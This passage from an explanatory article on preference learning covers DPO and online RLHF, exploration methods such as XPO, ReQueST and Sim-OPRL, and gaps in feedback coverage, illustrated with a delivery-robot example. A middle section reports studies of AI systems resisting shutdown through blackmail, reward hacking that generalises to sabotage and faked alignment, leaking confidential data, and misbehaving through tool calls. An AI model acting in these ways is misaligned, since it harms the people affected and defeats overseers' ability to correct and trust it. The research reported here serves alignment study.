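They tested this by making the two jobs about equally hard. Online training gained only about 1 point when the summaries were two words long, and nothing when the reward counted the words a summary shared with a reference text. Both results fit the explanation, although two-word summaries may also leave either method little room to improve.

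Both papers imply that training a policy against a fixed reward model does not correct the reward model's blind spots. If the courier's reward model wrongly gives the playground path 2 points, the path will score 2 points however often the policy proposes it. A KL penalty may make the policy propose the path less often, but it cannot correct the score. Correcting it requires a new human judgement, and neither theorem covers training that collects new judgements.

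### What researchers measured in 2026

*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) reports a direct comparison using models trained on HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers. As DPO moved the model further from its reference, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept improving, but its win rate against the reference rose and then fell. In the online run, the reward model's score and the win rate both rose throughout.

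The held-out comparisons came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, so they tested the model on old answers instead of the ones it was now writing. Tien and colleagues found the same problem in robots whose reward models passed accuracy tests on recorded runs. A developer who used held-out accuracy to decide when to stop DPO would have trained for too long.

At small KL distances, however, where the model still wrote answers much like those in the data, DPO had a higher win rate than online training at the same distance. The online run might also have declined if it had gone on longer.

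Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested how much of the online advantage depends on new answers. Their method, DP3O, fits a separate preference model to the human comparisons and uses its predicted probabilities as extra labels for the same pairs. The policy writes nothing new during training. They compared it with DPO and with an iterative version of DPO, in which the policy writes new answers in each of three rounds and a preference model labels them. A larger reward model stood in for the human judge, and in some runs the researchers flipped a share of its labels:

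| Method | New answers during training | Average win rate, no labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | No | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With accurate labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and the iterative method. This supports Swamy and colleagues' view that part of the online advantage comes from learning a separate reward rather than from the new answers.

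Relying on that reward is risky, as the last column shows. With nearly half the labels flipped, the preference model was poor, and the iterative method's win rate fell from 19.3% after one round to 11.3% after three. Label noise caused this failure, but a reward model that is wrong about answers missing from its data could harm online training in the same way.

### From conversations to tool use

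People have at least seen the prompts where DPO has blind spots. The gap in human feedback is wider when a model trained on conversations starts to act as an agent, reading files, sending emails and running programs.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported on models they had trained on coding tasks with flaws that let a model earn the reward without solving the problem. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to exploit these flaws, which is known as reward hacking, also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Further safety training on chat-like prompts made the models' behaviour look good in conversation, but misalignment remained in agentic tasks.

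Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar pattern in controlled experiments. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code with hidden security flaws. Training on such code is known to make models give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but 25% were when they asked the same questions and told the model to format its answers like code. Models trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations still gave misaligned answers in code-like contexts.

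The questions were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the context. Training on the conversations had taught the model to behave well in settings that resembled conversations. In this experiment, the insecure code caused the bad behaviour, and missing coverage explains only why the good data didn't correct it everywhere.

The most detailed report from a developer concerns Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes took seriously harmful actions to protect themselves or their goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations in a longer account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*: safety training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, other training had generalised badly,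 or safety training had not covered such situations. They conclude that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations without tools.

Their most direct evidence comes from a small change to the safety training. They added descriptions of tools that were never needed and more varied background instructions, but left the users' requests unchanged. Models then improved faster on tests designed to elicit misbehavior, although the effect was small and the experiment changed the tools and the instructions together.

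They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it gave in to temptation in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime:

| Added training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting temptation in scenarios much like the tests | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss ethics and values | 3% |
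| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The 10,000 close matches barely helped, although they should have worked best for their size if only coverage of situations mattered. The advice data worked far better, even though they contained only conversations in which the user faced the dilemma. The advice data and the tests shared the reasons for acting well, and these reasons may have linked conversations to agentic tasks. Similarly, in the courier example, comparisons of two roads reveal how the user would rank a canal path because noise matters on all three.

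The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that misalignment did not increase during further reinforcement learning. But that training used only tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it could not show whether training for coding or other skills had caused misalignment. A successful remedy is also limited evidence about the cause, since good safety data might suppress a behaviour whatever caused it.

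Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios much like the tests, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models from several developers still took harmful actions in other simulated jobs.

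Safety tests can also cover too few situations. *AM-Bench* (2026) found almost no misalignment when a scenario contained neither a threat to the model nor an opportunity to misbehave. When both were present, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost none. A developer who tested Gemini 3 Flash only in scenarios with neither would have seen little misalignment.

### Other explanations for misaligned agents

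Reward hacking can cause misalignment even when coverage stays the same. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on two versions of the same 103 coding problems. One version had incorrect tests that the model could exploit to pass, and the other had those flaws fixed. Models that learned to exploit the flaws became more misaligned in unrelated scenarios, and the others did not. Missing situations cannot explain this difference because the problems were the same. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, though the effect was smaller in models with prior safety training.

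Models may also produce text and tool calls by partly separate processes. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that models sometimes refuse a harmful request in writing while carrying it out through a tool call. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models refused certain prompts as chatbots but broke the rules on the same prompts when they had tools. If the two processes were fully separate, safety training would have to include tool calls. The success of Anthropic's advice data counts against full separation, because training on text alone changed what the model did with tools. However, that result concerns harm the model initiated, and a model might need different training to refuse harmful instructions.

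Adding examples of tool use to the training data can even increase harmful behaviour. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained the same Llama model on records of tool use and tested whether it would leak secrets or commit blackmail. Training on harmless records raised the rate of such behaviour to 15.5%, and training on ToolACE, a separate tool-use dataset, raised it to 7.3%. Both rates were clearly above the original model's. Harmless records show a model how to use tools, but they may contain no case in which it could gain by misusing them.

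Models trained on behaviour that is right in one context can also repeat it where it is wrong and does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found this in a study covering gender equality, privacy and physical safety. General safety data did little to correct the problem, but data from the affected area helped substantially. Adding such data is also the remedy for missing coverage, but here the fault came from what the training data contained, so a developer could not have found it by looking only for missing situations.

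These explanations can be true together. Reward hacking or pretraining may give a model a harmful tendency, and safety training that covers only conversations may then fail to remove it in agentic tasks. Developers can test each part separately by fixing the flawed rewards while keeping the tasks the same, or by changing the situations in the safety data while keeping everything else the same.

### How far pretraining and written principles reach

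A language model starts with far more information than the courier's reward model because it is first trained on a vast collection of text, before anyone compares its answers. This stage is called pretraining. The text includes descriptions of playgrounds and the children who use them, so the model may avoid route C without a single comparison. Shen and colleagues proved that a Bayesian learner keeps its prior belief about any weight its comparisons do not inform, and much of a language model's prior comes from pretraining.

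The prior from pretraining can be harmful as well as helpful. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model behaves as its pretraining would predict. In the blackmail test, this may mean continuing a dramatic story about a machine that fights for its survival. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with its safety training being tied to the Claude character.

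They therefore tried to change the prior by training models on artificial documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems that act well. The stories did not target the scenarios in the tests. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

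Jose and Stastny got a less encouraging result with a similar technique. They wanted to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment, so they trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful and acceptable way to find flaws. The model expressed this view when questioned, defended it in debates and approved of its own hacks. After it learned to hack, however, it was more misaligned than models that had never trained on the documents, with combined misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

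The same researchers also used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, and models that learned to hack then adopted those views. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one. The later training also differed, because Anthropic's models went on to tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while these models went on to tasks that rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking in tasks that encourage it.

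Jose and Stastny also cite Korbak and colleagues (2026), who found that the effects of training on alignment documents often did not persist through later training or extend to more realistic tests.

A model's statements about its principles are weak evidence of what it will do in a situation its training left out. Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on written principles. None of them blackmailed anyone in the agentic tests, but two sent confidential documents to an outside address on a prompt where the original model had declined to.

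## Ways to get feedback on states the agent does not visit

To learn what the user thinks of the playground path, the courier's makers need somebody to judge a crossing, real or imagined. There are four main ways to get such a judgement:

| Method | What it can reveal | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the new policy's runs | Preferences about whatever the policy now does | Fresh labels in every round | Behaviour the policy never tries |
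| Ask about imagined runs | Preferences about places no robot has been | A model of the environment and the data to build it | Scenes that the model gets wrong or people misjudge |
| Explore widely before asking | Preferences about anything the robot can reach | Many runs, some of them harmful | Places where one visit is one too many |
| Stage or simulate failures | How bad particular failures are | Staging them safely and labelling them | Failures that nobody thought of |

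### Labelling what the new policy does

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why online feedback can require far fewer labels than judging a fixed dataset. According to its "coverage improvement principle", a large enough batch of labels moves the policy closer to the best one, and the improved policy produces more informative runs.

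For example, suppose another version of the courier takes the main road in 99% of runs and the canal path in 1%. The makers train it with DPO, using a penalty weight β of 0.2. The canal path's true lead is 1 point, so the best policy under the KL penalty takes the canal path in

$$\frac{0.01 \times e^{1/0.2}}{0.99 + 0.01 \times e^{1/0.2}} \approx 60\%$$

of runs. In the first 1,000 random pairs, only about 20 compare the two routes, so the makers' estimate of the lead has a standard error of about 0.5. The table shows what happens in the next round if the estimate is right, or is wrong by one standard error:

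| Estimated lead | New share of canal runs | Useful pairs in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 195 |
| 1 (true) | 60% | 480 |
| 1.5 | 95% | 98 |

Even a poor first estimate gives the makers about five times as many useful pairs in the second round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Kim and colleagues prove that the error shrinks from round to round according to

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

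Here *r*ₖ is the distance between the policy's weights after round *k* and the best weights, *C*(*r*) is the worst coverage coefficient of any policy within distance *r* of the best weights, *n* is the number of labels per round, and *a* combines the constants. *C*(*r*) falls as *r* falls, which further reduces the error in the next round.

If a learner is limited to the starting policy's answers, its coverage stays poor throughout training. It needs on the order of *C*/ε² labels to get within ε of the best weights, where *C* is the coverage coefficient at the start. Again ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, with *C* = 1,000, a starting distance of up to 5 and a target error of 0.1, it needs 100,000 labels, compared with about 4,000 for online training.

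The proof requires a first batch that is large enough for the starting coverage. With 100 pairs instead of 1,000, there is a 13% chance that no pair includes both routes, in which case the makers learn nothing about the canal path. The proof also requires that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy be the starting policy reweighted by a linear function of known features. The judge must also express the preferences the makers care about. If an AI system supplies the labels, the policy converges on that system's preferences, including any errors in them.

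### Behaviour the policy never samples

In this kind of training, each update multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by positive factors. A route that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero. The original courier never takes the playground or canal path, so people would see neither, no matter how many of its new runs they labeled.

A very small probability can be almost as bad. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, study a problem with just two actions, in which the starting policy rarely takes the better one. They prove that online DPO can fail to find it for as many as

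$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds of one comparison each. With β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. A small β lets the policy move far from its starting point, but only after somebody has judged the rare action.

Their remedy, XPO, gives the policy a reason to try something new. It adds one term to DPO's loss:

$$\text{DPO loss} + \alpha \sum_{i} \ln \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

where the *ỹ*ᵢ are answers written by the reference model and α sets the strength of the effect. The added term falls when those answers become less likely, so training moves probability towards other answers wherever the comparisons allow it. In each round, the judge compares one answer from the current policy with one from the reference model. If the policy was right to be optimistic about a new answer, it earns a high reward, and if it was wrong, the judge's label corrects it.

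In the courier example, two of the route-choosing policies from the previous section had the same DPO loss, although one kept to the main road and the other crossed the playground on 90% of deliveries. The reference model usually names the main road, so the optimistic term that XPO adds favours the policy that crosses the playground. The user would soon object, but only after the robot had crossed a few times. Optimism does much less harm when the new behaviour is a paragraph of text that only the judge will read.

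Xie and colleagues prove that the number of labels XPO needs depends on coverability, which is the coverage coefficient under the best possible dataset. With two actions, coverability is at most 2 regardless of the starting policy, because a dataset split evenly between the actions covers every policy. The proof also assumes a finite limit on the ratio between any policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. XPO can therefore find rare answers, but the theorem does not apply to answers that have zero probability under the reference model.

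The evidence from language models is limited. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with XPO for three rounds, with another model as judge, scored 29.4 on one chat benchmark and 27.2 on another. The same model trained without the extra term scored 27.3 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be due to chance.

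### A model that never chose emergency treatment

Gaps in early training can cause an agent to stop taking an important action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical language model to assess simulated patients with chest or abdominal complaints. The model asks about one finding at a time and then chooses one of five actions, such as emergency treatment. A program that knows each patient's true condition scores the choice and subtracts 0.03 points per question.

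The model first learned from example conversations. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from those examples, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sampled run. Labelling its runs would not have helped, because none contained the action it needed to learn. The test included only 14 high-risk patients with 12 runs each, so the true rate of choosing emergency treatment could still have been around 1%.

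They did not try to repair that model with reinforcement learning. They did try with a milder version, which had kept 30% of the high-risk examples and still chose emergency treatment in 21% of sampled runs:

| Model | Average score, all patients | Average score, high-risk patients | High-risk patients with a near-optimal run in 12 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.337 | −0.285 | 14 of 14 |
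| With extra reward for informative questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 2 of 14 |
| With asking and deciding trained separately | 0.292 | 0.040 | 5 of 14 |

Both methods raised the average score for high-risk patients, but neither made the near-optimal behaviour reliable, and that behaviour became harder to find. Murphy and Saenz suggest that training reinforced easier strategies nearby, such as asking fewer questions or asking about everything. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers mean little.

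The reward in this study came from a program and not from people's preferences, which helps to separate the problem of inaccurate feedback from that of missing feedback. The program would have scored emergency treatment correctly at any time, but the first model produced no emergency treatment for it to score. The overall average would also have misled anyone choosing between the three models in the table, since the model with the highest average did worst on high-risk patients.

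### Asking about imagined behaviour

People can judge a situation without anyone bringing it about. ReQueST, the method from Reddy and colleagues that appeared earlier with the trolley problem, generates hypothetical behaviour for people to label. It works as follows:

1. Train a model of the environment on recordings that nobody has labelled. The model learns where runs start and how each action changes the state.
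2. Use this model to generate new trajectories. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels.
3. Repeat step 2 until the user is satisfied with the reward model, then plan the agent's actions with the two models.

To generate a question, the software looks for the trajectory that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

The first term measures how useful the question would be. The second penalizes unrealistic trajectories, where *p*(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the environment model. A large λ keeps the questions realistic. With λ = 0, the software can propose whatever is most informative, including scenes that make no sense to the user.

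Reddy and colleagues use four versions of *J*, each of which produces its own questions. The last column applies them to the courier, with a noise weight of −1 and a playground weight of zero in every reward model:

| Objective | Purpose | Route it would select for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement between the networks | Settle what the reward model is unsure about | No preference between the canal and playground paths, which are equally quiet |
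| Highest predicted reward | Catch behaviour that the model overrates | The canal or playground path, tied |
| Lowest predicted reward | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | The back street |
| Greatest distance from labelled behaviour | Cover more of the possible situations | The playground path |

Searching for disagreement would not single out the playground, because all the networks have the same error. Searching for the worst route would miss it, because the reward model does not yet penalise crossings. The other two objectives are likely to find it, which is a good reason to use several at once.

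In the main safety experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. It trained from one corner, far from the trap, and was tested from the opposite corner, with the trap close by and in its way. Two baseline methods collected feedback only on states that an agent visited from the training corner. In one, the agent followed its current reward model, and in the other it moved at random. Neither baseline's reward model identified any unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

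In the starting demonstrations, the agent travelled up and to the right to reach the goal, so the reward model predicted that going further in that direction would be even better. The method searched for high predicted reward, so its early questions were about the far corner. The user's labels corrected this mistake before any agent went there.

This is strong evidence that well-chosen questions can fill a gap in feedback, but the test was designed to have such a gap. When the agent started from the same corner in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. The user was a program that always labelled correctly. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the environment model for this test by hand, and each question could place the agent anywhere on the map in one jump.

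A learned environment model needs its own training data. In another test, the training environment contained only the handwritten digits 5 to 9, and the software had to generate questions about 0 to 4. It could do so because its image generator had been trained on all ten digits. In a car-racing game, where the generator learned from random driving, the method worked best when the questions covered only drives that were possible according to the model.

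### ReQueST with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested the method with human judges in a simulated 3D arena, where the agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe. Another contractor then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. About 94% of the human time went into the environment model.

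ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, whose agent fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of ReQueST's training falls were contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the final agent was about as safe as before. The safer ReQueST agent performed worse, collecting two of the three apples on average while the standard agent collected all three.

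The contractor could give the reward model this information because danger in the arena is gradual. An agent near the edge looks unsafe before it falls, so recordings of safe exploration contain scenes that deserve a low score. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no visible warning signs. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper. They also assume that people recognise danger when they see it, which may not be true if a future AI system finds subtle ways to tamper with its own reward.

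### Choosing questions with a doubtful model of the world

An imagined run is useful only if the robot could carry it out. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called Sim-OPRL. The method is pessimistic about how the environment works, so it avoids states where the recordings leave the outcome of an action unclear. Because it is optimistic about rewards, it collects feedback on policies that might be the best.

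The software first fits several models of the environment to the recordings. It then finds the best policy for each reward function that fits the user's answers so far, using a cautious version of those models. It picks the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, simulates a run of each and asks the user to choose between them. After the last question, it trains a final policy on the fitted reward minus penalties for uncertainty about the environment and the reward.

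Suppose the courier's makers use their street map as the environment model and score routes by noise and metres of playground. The playground path is best if the playground weight is positive, and the canal path is best if it is negative. Sim-OPRL would therefore select those two routes for the user to compare. The canal path scores 7 points higher under the user's true preferences, so the user would choose it 99.9% of the time. The makers would then infer that the weight is negative, without asking again about the main road or the back street.

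Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons different methods needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale:

| Simulated task | Most uncertain pairs of recorded runs | Sim-OPRL | Runs in the actual environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

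Imagined runs needed fewer comparisons than recorded ones on every task. On most tasks, real interaction needed even fewer, because it also improved the model of the environment. This is consistent with the theory, since Sim-OPRL's guarantee no longer contains a coverage coefficient for the reward but still contains one for the environment model.

The pessimism also limits which questions the method generates. Without a map, the courier's recordings would give no evidence of where the playground path leads. Sim-OPRL would treat the path as too uncertain to simulate, so its questions would be about the two roads. ReQueST with a low realism penalty might still generate a question about the playground, but the scene in it could be nonsense.

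### Exploring before anyone states a preference

The makers could also collect varied runs first and ask for judgements later. Chi Jin and colleagues introduced a theoretical version of this idea, called reward-free exploration, in 2020. The agent explores without receiving any reward, and tries to reach every state that some policy could reach with reasonable probability and to take every action there. The makers can then use the recordings to compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward function, without another run. The number of runs needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of a run.

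In 2023, Zhan and some of the same collaborators extended the idea to human comparisons in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first collects trajectories that would help identify a hidden reward, and people compare them only afterwards. Pace and colleagues say this method has theoretical guarantees but no practical implementation.

Exploration of this kind gives all-policy coverage, but it does not avoid harm, because nobody has yet defined harm. If the courier made 1,000 exploratory deliveries spread evenly over its four routes, it would cross the playground 250 times. Its average true reward would be −0.5, compared with 0.9 in the original recordings. The makers might accept this in a simulator, but they are unlikely to accept it on a real street.

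In *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues add a small number of new samples in the directions that the existing data cover worst. According to their theory, this approach is preferable when the data cover most features well and a few badly, as the courier's recordings do. A few short crossings of a closed playground would add the missing variation. Liu and colleagues also pool data from users with similar preferences, so another customer's judgements could fill the gap if that customer had already seen a robot on a playground. Recordings of agents performing several tasks can also widen coverage, as the multi-task demonstrations did for safety rules.

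Comparisons people have already made can partly guide exploration. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use them to form an initial belief about the reward and the environment. In each round, the learner randomly draws two possible combinations of reward and environment from that belief, finds the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks for a comparison. As the belief becomes more certain, the learner stops trying options that are probably bad.

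In the courier's first round, if the makers' belief gives the playground weight an even chance of being positive, each draw has a 50% chance of sending the robot across the playground. There is therefore a 75% chance that at least one of the two runs would cross it. Sim-OPRL might produce the same question without the robot leaving the depot.

### Staging and simulating failures

Developers who know what might go wrong can produce examples of it. Scored examples of failure improved one of the robot reward models described earlier, even on tasks such as pouring. ReQueST does something similar in simulation by searching for behavior with low predicted reward. When Reddy and colleagues removed each of the four objectives in turn, removing the low-reward objective hurt results most in the car-racing game, where the car rarely left the road in ordinary driving.

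Murphy and Saenz likewise suggest adding high-risk cases to the training examples, or sampling them more often, because reinforcement learning may not restore an action that early training left out. For physical robots, Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording accidents with cheap substitutes, such as dropped plastic cups for a robot that will handle porcelain. This works only if the environment model carries over from plastic to porcelain, and people have to score the imagined accident as if the cup were porcelain.

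Correcting for rare dangers can also worsen performance in ordinary cases. In the clinical study, training the model separately on when to ask questions and what to decide led it to ask everyone more questions. The share of low-risk patients with at least one near-optimal run fell from 92% to 16%. Developers who add failures to the data therefore also need to test the new policy on routine situations.

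Staged failures include only those that somebody listed. An automatic search for low predicted reward has a similar limit, which is why it selected the back street for the courier.

### A single question about the playground

The courier's makers could instead ask the user to choose between the main road and the playground path. The user would almost certainly pick the main road. One such answer would not quite prove that the user minds playgrounds, because a user who did not mind them would still pick the main road 27% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. But such a user would pick it in all of five independent comparisons only 0.14% of the time, while the actual user would do so 99% of the time.

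To measure how strong the dislike is, the makers should ask about a shorter crossing, because saturation makes answers about the full crossing less informative. If two imagined routes are equally noisy and differ only in that one crosses 24 metres of playground, the gap between them is 2.4 points. Each answer about this pair gives about 3.6 times as much information about the playground weight as an answer about the full crossing. A hundred such answers would estimate the true weight of −0.1 with a standard error of about 0.015.

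The hard part is thinking to ask about playgrounds, since nothing in the recordings would prompt the makers to do so. A search for novel routes could raise the question for them, but only if the software distinguishes playgrounds from other open ground.

The user also has to picture the scene correctly. If the makers generate a video of the crossing with a model trained on quiet streets, the video may show an empty playground. A user who judges only what is on the screen would see a silent route with nobody in the way, and would prefer it to the main road 73% of the time. More answers about the same video would make the makers more confident that the robot should cross. They would need to show the playground as it is when the robot makes deliveries, with children on it.
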